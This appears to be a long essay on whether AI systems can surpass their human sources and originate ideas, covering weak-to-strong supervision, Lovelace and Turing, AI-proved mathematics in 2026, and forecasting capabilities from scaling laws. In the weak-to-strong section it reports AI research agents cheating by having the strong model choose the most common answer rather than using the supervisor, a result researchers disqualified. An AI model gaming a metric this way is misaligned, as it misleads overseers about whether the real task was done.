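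DeepSeek's results show that training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may do little for other work. The version that learned only from checkable tasks scored 24.7 per cent on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests. After further training that included examples of other kinds of writing and rewards for preferred answers, the score was 87.6 per cent. The score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only from 77.9 to 79.8 per cent.

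*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in smaller models. Models trained with a check stayed weak at open-ended requests, and one trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better. Training with a reward model did improve answers to such requests. Training with a reward model on ordinary chat requests also improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with a check.

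A reward model can therefore teach more than the tasks it was made for, but its scores depend on what people can recognise as good. A model trained this way can still surpass them, since many readers can recognise a better novel than they could write. A reward model is less helpful with a long economic plan whose faults no reader would notice. Some other tasks can be checked reliably, but only very slowly. For example, a clinical trial can take years to show whether a drug works.

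### Weak supervisors and strong students

A supervisor who makes many mistakes can still be useful. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of a human supervisor. The small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, getting some wrong. A much larger model trained on these labels. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

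$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that scores 75 per cent has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve when trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

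The student could beat its supervisor because it already knew much of what it needed, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. Burns and colleagues describe this as eliciting the student's abilities rather than teaching it new ones. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this by proving that, for a simplified learner, pre-training makes the student's success possible by giving it a good starting point. The student then improves until it reaches a limit that depends on the supervisor's bias, so consistent mistakes do more lasting harm here too.

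A student can learn more from a weak supervisor if the labels most likely to be wrong are removed first. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label was right, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. In one test, the supervisor answered 43.1 per cent of general knowledge questions correctly, and the student answered 73.8 per cent correctly before training. Training on unfiltered labels raised the student's score to 74.7 per cent, and training on filtered labels raised it to 80.9 per cent. Correct answers would have raised it to 81.2 per cent. The method needs more than the weak supervisor, because training the filter requires correct answers to some similar questions.

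In 2026 AI agents took over some of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a stronger model with a weaker one. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a set of chat data. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000.

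The best method in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in programming. It brought no significant improvement to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, though researchers made only one early attempt.

The agents also found ways to cheat. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model choose that answer without using the supervisor. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result. The agents had raised the score further than two researchers had, but people still had to judge whether a high score measured what it was supposed to measure.

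None of these experiments shows a weak supervisor bringing out superhuman ability. The student models had been trained on much text by people who could do the tasks well, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made the models' abilities unusually easy to bring out.

### How far each method can go

| Method | Level it can reach |
|---|---|
| Faithful copying of sources that contribute equally | The average of the sources |
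| Cancelling out mistakes | Above every source, if their mistakes differ enough |
| Using each source where it is strongest | Above any one person across many fields, but not above the best specialist in each |
| Combining what different people know | Answers that no person had, made from things people knew |
| Learning from results | Above the best human, if the check is reliable and the learner sometimes succeeds |
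| Learning from a weak supervisor | Above the supervisor, up to what the student's other training allows |

Voting could in principle surpass even the best human. If the world's leading players made independent mistakes, a model that copied all of them could outplay the champion. But results from the chess models suggest this is harder with stronger players, because their remaining mistakes are more alike.

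Learning from results has the best record of surpassing the best humans, most clearly in board games. A learner can go beyond its human sources this way because each success gives it information they may not have had. Answers in mathematics and programming can also be checked reliably, so the same method could take a learner past the best people in those fields. Where nobody can tell a better answer from a merely more persuasive one, a learner can still surpass most people by drawing on what many of them know, but training it to surpass the best of them, or finding out whether it has, is much harder.

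## Whether a machine can originate anything

Someone can accept that a machine may find better moves or proofs than its makers and still deny that it originates anything, because everything it does follows from what people set up. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the best-known statement of this view in 1843, in her notes to an article she had translated about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed.

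### What Lovelace claimed

Babbage wanted the engine to take its instructions from punched cards, like those that controlled looms at the time. In her final note, Lovelace warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, she said, but it could not anticipate a mathematical truth. She then showed how it could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones.

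Lovelace thought the engine could produce results that people did not already have. In an earlier note, she pointed out that people could give it a formula without working it out first, as long as they knew the series of operations. Her example was a set of about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the Moon's motion. Astronomers' published values for 14 of them differed even in sign, and only 101 matched exactly. The engine would not make the astronomers' arithmetic mistakes. She also imagined people inventing arbitrary formulae and getting results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she expected little practical benefit.

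Her claim was therefore that the engine could reach new results, but only by steps that people already knew. This description fits a programmer's list of rules for noughts and crosses much better than it fits a learning machine such as MENACE.

Later critics generalized Ada Lovelace's description of the Analytical Engine to all machines. They claimed that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, that it can never do anything really new, or that it can never take anyone by surprise. Alan Turing answered these claims separately in 1950.

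### Turing's replies

The physicist Douglas Hartree had already noted that Lovelace's remark did not rule out a future machine that learned. Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns. If a learning machine can originate something, Lovelace's engine could have done so too with the right program. She had no evidence of this, and Turing did not blame her for not claiming it.

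After describing his child machine, Turing returned to the rule that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Someone who programs a calculation wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine usually has no such picture. Turing thought it strange to apply the rule to such a machine. Abramson (2008), in *Turing’s Responses to Two Objections*, argues that this is the real importance of learning machines in Turing's thinking, and that they are not part of his answer to objections from mathematical logic.

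People ordered every multiplication inside a trained network, so a critic can still say that the network does only "what we know how to order." But if ordering a machine to learn counts as knowing how to order whatever it learns, then that phrase includes skills that nobody has, and machines could acquire them without breaking the rule.

Turing answered the rule about novelty by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known general principles. If having teachers disqualifies an idea, hardly anyone has ever had an original one, so a critic needs a standard that at least some people can meet. Turing's question does not show that any machine is original.

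Turing answered the claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way. He also expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised takes as much of a creative act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

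Surprise is still weak evidence of originality. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the one for an untried number. Trying every number would take about 600 million years, so the program could keep surprising people indefinitely without having anything like an idea.

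His explanation of why people expect no surprises is more useful. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians often assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, so there is no merit in working them out. Nobody's mind works like this. For example, the person who wrote the Nim program described earlier could still lose to it.

Turing also compared minds to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a pile above a critical size, the disturbance can keep growing. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into one produces less than one idea in reply on average. He thought a few are supercritical, and that one idea can lead them to a whole theory.

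If each idea leads to $r$ more on average, and $r$ is less than 1, the total number of ideas is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

With $r$ at 0.9, one idea produces ten in all, including itself. With $r$ at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone has about 117, and the total grows without limit. So a small improvement in a mind could greatly increase the number of ideas it produces. The comparison also shows how a person's idea could lead a machine to produce ideas that the original did not contain. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical but gave no evidence that one could, and he called the comparison a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than an argument.

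### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, the issue came up again in the journal *Science*, this time with a working example. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which can make them both effective and dangerous.

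Wiener's main example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to outplay Samuel but was still clumsy in the endgame. It judged moves by adding up weighted factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. It adjusted the weights using past games, so a trick that used to beat it might stop working. The list of factors was fixed, but people who had played such machines told Wiener that the machines showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

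Samuel disagreed in a reply published in *Science* four months later. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it "which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

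Samuel took this side even though his own program had learned to beat him, but he and Wiener were partly talking about different things. Samuel had put in the factors, the method of adjusting the weights and the aim of winning. He had not put in the final weights, because he did not know them. Wiener was therefore right about skill, as Samuel's program showed.

Samuel was right that his draughts program had no aim beyond winning, if it had an aim at all. But his point does little to answer Wiener's fears. Wiener imagined an automatic factory that makes as many bottles as possible and bankrupts its owner with unsold stock. The owner set the aim and the rules, and the bankruptcy followed from them. A machine can therefore do things its makers would have forbidden, even if its only purposes are the ones they gave it.

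Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will is also too narrow. A person's aims come from genes, upbringing and circumstances, yet most people think that the person has a real will. If they are right, the fact that a machine's aims have prior causes does not by itself settle whether those aims are its own.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about what computers could do than their exchange suggests. In comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) predicted that computers would take over many tasks that Wiener had once thought beyond them. He still objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

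Neither argument settles who deserves the credit. Samuel deserves full credit for a program that learns. He deserves about as much credit for a winning move he could not have found as a chess teacher does for a pupil's best game. The rest need not all go to the program, because some of it may belong to nobody, as when lucky weather leads to a good harvest.

### What counts as creative

The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and this is the definition researchers use most often. The idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in history. A schoolchild who works out Pythagoras's theorem without help has been creative in the weaker sense.

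Boden also described three ways of being creative. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an existing set of rules, such as a chess opening that no one has tried. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves, so people can have ideas that made no sense before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

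AlphaGo's most famous move is a good example of the exploratory kind. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix discusses this move, move 37, in which the program placed a stone where no expert expected it. The move was legal, so it was always possible, but it made experts rethink their understanding of Go. Delacroix accepts that it was a deeper surprise than the ones Turing got from his own careless calculations.

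Delacroix still denies that it was origination in Lovelace's sense, and thinks Turing was wrong to replace originality with surprise. For Delacroix, originating something means challenging people's shared expectations while remaining intelligible to them. This requires the ability to interpret those expectations, which Delacroix thought learning machines lacked in 2021.

This is a reasonable description of what a great novelist or reformer does, but it is a very demanding definition of originality, because it comes close to requiring transformational creativity every time. People call a chess champion original for finding a brilliant sacrifice, though it does not challenge the rules of chess. They also call a mathematician original for settling an old conjecture, even if the proof leaves everyone's idea of mathematics as it was.

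The American AI researchers Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter test in 2001 and named it after Lovelace. A machine passes the *Lovelace Test* if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story or a proof.
2. The output is not a fluke such as a hardware error, but comes from a process that the machine can repeat.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

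Turing's number program fails because he could explain every reply. MENACE fails too, since Michie could account for any move by counting beads and going back through the games. The third condition is much harder to apply to a modern language model, because the result depends on what counts as an explanation. If its developers only have to say that it learned from a great deal of text and then predicted one word after another, no language model can ever pass. If they have to trace the output through billions of parameters, a model may pass even when its output is dull.

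The test also makes originality depend on what the designers understand. If researchers came to understand every part of a network, its past work would no longer count as original, even though the work had not changed. Few people would say Mozart's music had stopped being original if neuroscientists explained his brain. The test is better as a check on Lovelace's actual claim, because designers who cannot explain an output did not know the steps for producing it.

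### Choosing the problems

Mathematics is a good place to apply these ideas, because people can check whether a result is correct and usually whether it is new. In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled a series of famous open problems, though people nearly always chose which problems the systems attempted.

The Jacobian conjecture is a typical case. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge set the model Claude Fable 5 to work on it in July and then announced that the conjecture was false.

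OpenAI worked on a larger scale, releasing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October. Mathematicians now call the release "The Drop", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The manuscripts solved or advanced 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Nobody had to steer the model through each proof, but the list of open problems already reflected a good deal of human judgment about which answers were worth having.

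A result from August is a partial exception. Jarred Sumner had asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the *zeta function*, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Their positions determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Claude proved a new theorem about the zeros that month, but not the hypothesis itself. Sumner had chosen the general area, but nobody had asked for that theorem, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of his request.

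A machine can work independently without originating anything. Also in August, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The agents took eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote none of the mathematics or code except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents had more independence than most research students, but mathematicians had known a proof of the theorem since the 1990s.

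### Finding the ideas

The August result also has an unusually good record of where its main idea came from. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces about three and a half hours of work by one copy of Claude. Another copy, which was running the session, had told it to develop an idea for limiting how many zeros could lie off the line. The first copy found that this did not work. It then turned the same mathematical object around and used it in a way its instructions had not suggested. The resulting paper lists Claude as its author and credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

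This is strong evidence against the claim that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do. No person knew the steps, and the instructions that Claude departed from didn't come from a person either. It probably also passes the Lovelace Test, because nobody can derive the decisive turn from the model's design, and the published record shows what the copy tried and in what order but leaves out its private reasoning.

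In October a model also produced the main idea behind a surprising result in computer science. The *3SUM* problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent 2. They had assumed the same about the exponent 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

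According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two human authors simplified and strengthened it. They did real mathematics, but they started from an argument that already worked. The improvement in speed is tiny, saving about 1 per cent of the steps for a list of a million numbers, if each step takes the same time as before. But the result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

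A month later, the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reports that the company's research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

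The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Alpöge released on 20 November, was more of a joint effort. He had worked with an internal version of Claude for months. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he directed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives one example. The proof uses a chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of making the chain's length the square root of a quantity $X$.

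Alpöge's choice of approach may have been essential. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician Persiflage (2026) suggests that Alpöge's record owes something both to his skill with AI and to his access to better models and more computing power. No published experiment separates these two factors. But even if Alpöge's guidance was essential, he did not have to match Claude's ability to provide it, and he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

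A human may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If the draft is correct, Claude's part in the other proof would be no less original, since two people can independently have the same new idea, but it would be weaker evidence that Claude has an ability people lack.

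### Judging the results

The Xena Project found that about 325 of OpenAI's manuscripts (45 per cent) came with proofs that a computer can check. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but Lean's users confirmed it within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the users ran it through several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. To confirm that the proof was of the right theorem, people also compared its final theorem with a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already agreed on.

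No checker can determine whether a theorem is worth proving, or whether its proof is a good one. Mathematicians still have to judge that, and they are divided. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why things are true, and that this proof does not explain that at all. James Maynard of Oxford, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, thinks it could rank among the greatest mathematical results once people understand it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has not decided whether to pay. Its president pointed out that the rules date from before AI.

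The proof is new by Boden's definition, and it was a surprise. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a group of experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another problem on the Clay Institute's list before the end of the year. The conclusion was not surprising, because mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true, whereas the answer to 3SUM went against expectations.

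The proof's value depends partly on what people want from it. Hundreds of papers assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the proof makes their results more secure even if nobody understands why the hypothesis is true. For people who want to understand prime numbers, most of the value is still to come. Delacroix's requirement that original work be intelligible would exclude this proof for now, but not the one by Physical Superintelligence, which human experts have gone through and understood, according to Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the conjecture. Treating the two proofs differently is awkward, because whether a machine had an original idea should not depend on how quickly people understand it.

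### Whether this is only recombination

Sceptics can accept all of these results and still say that the machines only rearranged what people had given them, and they have good evidence from the mathematics. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker statement that is a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said the proof used many things that people had already toyed with.

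Some of the borrowing was hard to see. In a video that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complains that nobody knew examples found by Claude relied on work by the mathematicians Elkies and Klagsbrun until someone reverse-engineered the examples. Another post by theHigherGeometer quotes an author who discovered that his unfinished paper had been public since January 2025, and who believes that AI models later took it in. This is unconfirmed, but developers rarely publish all their training data, so outsiders can seldom rule out that an idea that looks new came from a draft few people had read.

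Mathematicians value *theory building*, which means creating concepts that explain why many statements are true. Before anyone had the concept of negative numbers, for example, nobody could subtract three from two. Sceptics can also point out that no AI system has clearly produced a concept of this kind. In Boden's terms, AI's work so far may be combinational and exploratory but not yet transformational.

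But combining known ideas is a large part of what people call creativity. Someone who knows 1,000 techniques can choose five of them in more than eight trillion ways, and almost all of those combinations are useless. As with Ashby's doodling child, producing combinations is easy, and the achievement is finding one that works. Keating said of the quasi-Riemann proof that people had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put its pieces together, which suggests that the pieces were already available and the missing step was combining them.

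The complaints about Elkies and Klagsbrun are about credit, and they may be entirely fair. A person who used the same work without acknowledging it would deserve the same criticism. But that person might still have used it to find something new, so the missing credit is not evidence that the result is unoriginal.

The Riemann proof makes the sceptics' position harder to defend, because recombination doesn't look like much of a limit whether or not the proof needed a new idea. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure that solving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If they were right, the proof contains one or the other, and Claude probably had a large share in finding it. If they were wrong, known techniques can prove much more than the best mathematicians believed, and a machine that only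 recombines those techniques can get further than they did.

Keating's first impression was that the proof has "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one. Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of it is a deep conceptual advance and how much is existing technique. Mathematicians could take years to find out. The best sign of a new concept would be mathematicians using it on problems that nobody gave to Claude.

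## What makers can predict about a system before it is trained

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived about 24 years earlier than Terence Tao had guessed. Tao had not trained the model, so his error doesn't show that the people who build AI systems predict equally badly. The people who train a system know its design, its data and how much computation they will use, and they have watched earlier systems train. How much they can predict depends on whether the target is a single output, the average error on text, performance at a particular task, or the highest level the system could ever reach.

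### Single outputs

Turing defied anyone to predict the replies of a Manchester program that used only 1,000 units of storage. If each unit held a single binary digit, the storage would have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible contents, a number with 302 digits. Turing thought that even a thousand years of watching the replies would not be enough to predict new ones.

Turing could predict any reply his program gave, because he knew the rules and could work through them. He pointed out that digital computers are easier to predict than most of nature. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills someone a year later, but a computer moves between definite states, so tiny errors do not grow. A second computer with a full description of the first can therefore predict everything it does.

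A second computer used to predict the result of training generally has to do the same work as the first. A team that wanted to know exactly what a language model would write after training would have to carry out the training, or an equally long calculation, and would have the model by the time it had the answer.

A prediction about the result can be easy even when the individual steps are unpredictable. If a good club player sits down against a modern chess engine, nobody in the room can list the engine's moves in advance. Anyone who could would be able to play as well as the engine. But they all know who will win. Under the usual rating formula, a player who is $d$ points stronger than the opponent has an expected score of

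$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

With a gap of 1,600 points, the weaker player can expect about one point from 10,000 games.

That confidence comes from the engine's past games. A team about to train a new program has no such games to study and no trained network to inspect, so it has to rely on earlier systems and small trial versions.

### Average error on text

Small trials are very good at predicting one thing, a language model's *loss*. The model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

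A *scaling law* is a formula that links loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this one:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, since nobody can predict every word of a text. The researchers' results gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

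$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetical operations, so the same formula also links loss to computation:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.58 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.94 |
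| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.81 |

The last step takes a hundred times as much computation and halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12.

Developers use such formulas to decide whether an expensive training run is worth starting. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

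A forecast from small training runs is good only if the large run uses the same recipe and the recipe works equally well at both scales. Some improvements barely help a small model but help a large one a great deal. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A team that tested it only on small models might decide not to use it.

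Recipes also change from year to year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Over those years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Predictions from a curve fitted to the 2019 recipe would therefore have been far too pessimistic about later models.

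### From average error to ability

Makers could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model could do. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying that test loss is predictable, but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

Some of the mystery is arithmetic. As with the 200-step solution described earlier, small gains at each step multiply. For a task that needs ten correct steps in a row, the figures are:

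| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily at single steps will seem useless for a long time at problems that require ten correct steps, and then quickly become good at them. If researchers give it 20 such problems when it gets each step right half the time, there is a 98 per cent chance that it will solve none of them. They could easily conclude that it has no ability.

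A model can also gain a skill with little change in its average loss, because the average covers every token, including commas. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The model has learned to add, but this lowers its average loss by less than 0.0005.

These two effects were central to a dispute over *emergent abilities*. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the term for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply.

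Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers marked the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, over 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, both of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues marked arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

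The reply convincingly shows that a model's score can jump without any abrupt change inside the model. But all-or-nothing marking is often the right kind, because one false step invalidates a proof and a customer wants a program that fully works. For the people affected, the ability does arrive suddenly. Makers can predict it only if they have thought of the task beforehand and found a way to measure partial success.

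Even then, the calculation depends on its assumptions. If a model with 90 per cent accuracy at each step also notices and corrects half its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 95 per cent and its success rate on the ten-step task rises from 35 to 60 per cent. On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent and three wrong ones 20 per cent each will choose correctly. If it later gives the right answer 45 per cent and one wrong answer 50 per cent, it will choose incorrectly, even though it has become better at predicting the right answer.

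### Forecasting performance at tasks

Later research has not produced a law that predicts performance on tasks as dependably as the one that predicts loss. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to find one in 2025, and found that performance followed a predictable curve only 39 per cent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the curve completely.

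METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has had more success with a cruder method. For each model, it estimates how long a person would need for the programming tasks that the model fails half the time, and plots that time against the model's release date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, so the time doubled about every 5.3 months.

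Someone who extended that line by six months would have predicted 6.6 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The forecast could have been anywhere from about right to ten times too low.

The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every length 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also be distorted if METR recruited stronger programmers to time the harder tasks, but the public data are not enough to check this.

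A steady trend can change pace. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, and to more reinforcement learning. Nobody could have predicted that change from the earlier scores alone. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A forecast that assumed a steady pace would therefore have worked for WeirdML but failed for the index.

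Forecasts are least reliable when they extend from tests to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. METR had estimated in August 2025 that GPT-5 could handle tasks of about the same length, but those were well-defined problems that a program can mark. The agents' success rate also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

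*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and success on the two-to-four-hour tasks did double in seven months. But the finding suggests that a reliable trend on tests may be a poor guide to real jobs.

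### The break in OpenAI's record

Even average loss became harder to extrapolate in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the models have not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. When the loss reached about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another.

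Those small differences add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives the right token a typical probability of 47 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-3.5. Over 100 tokens, it gives the actual text a probability nearly ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 does.

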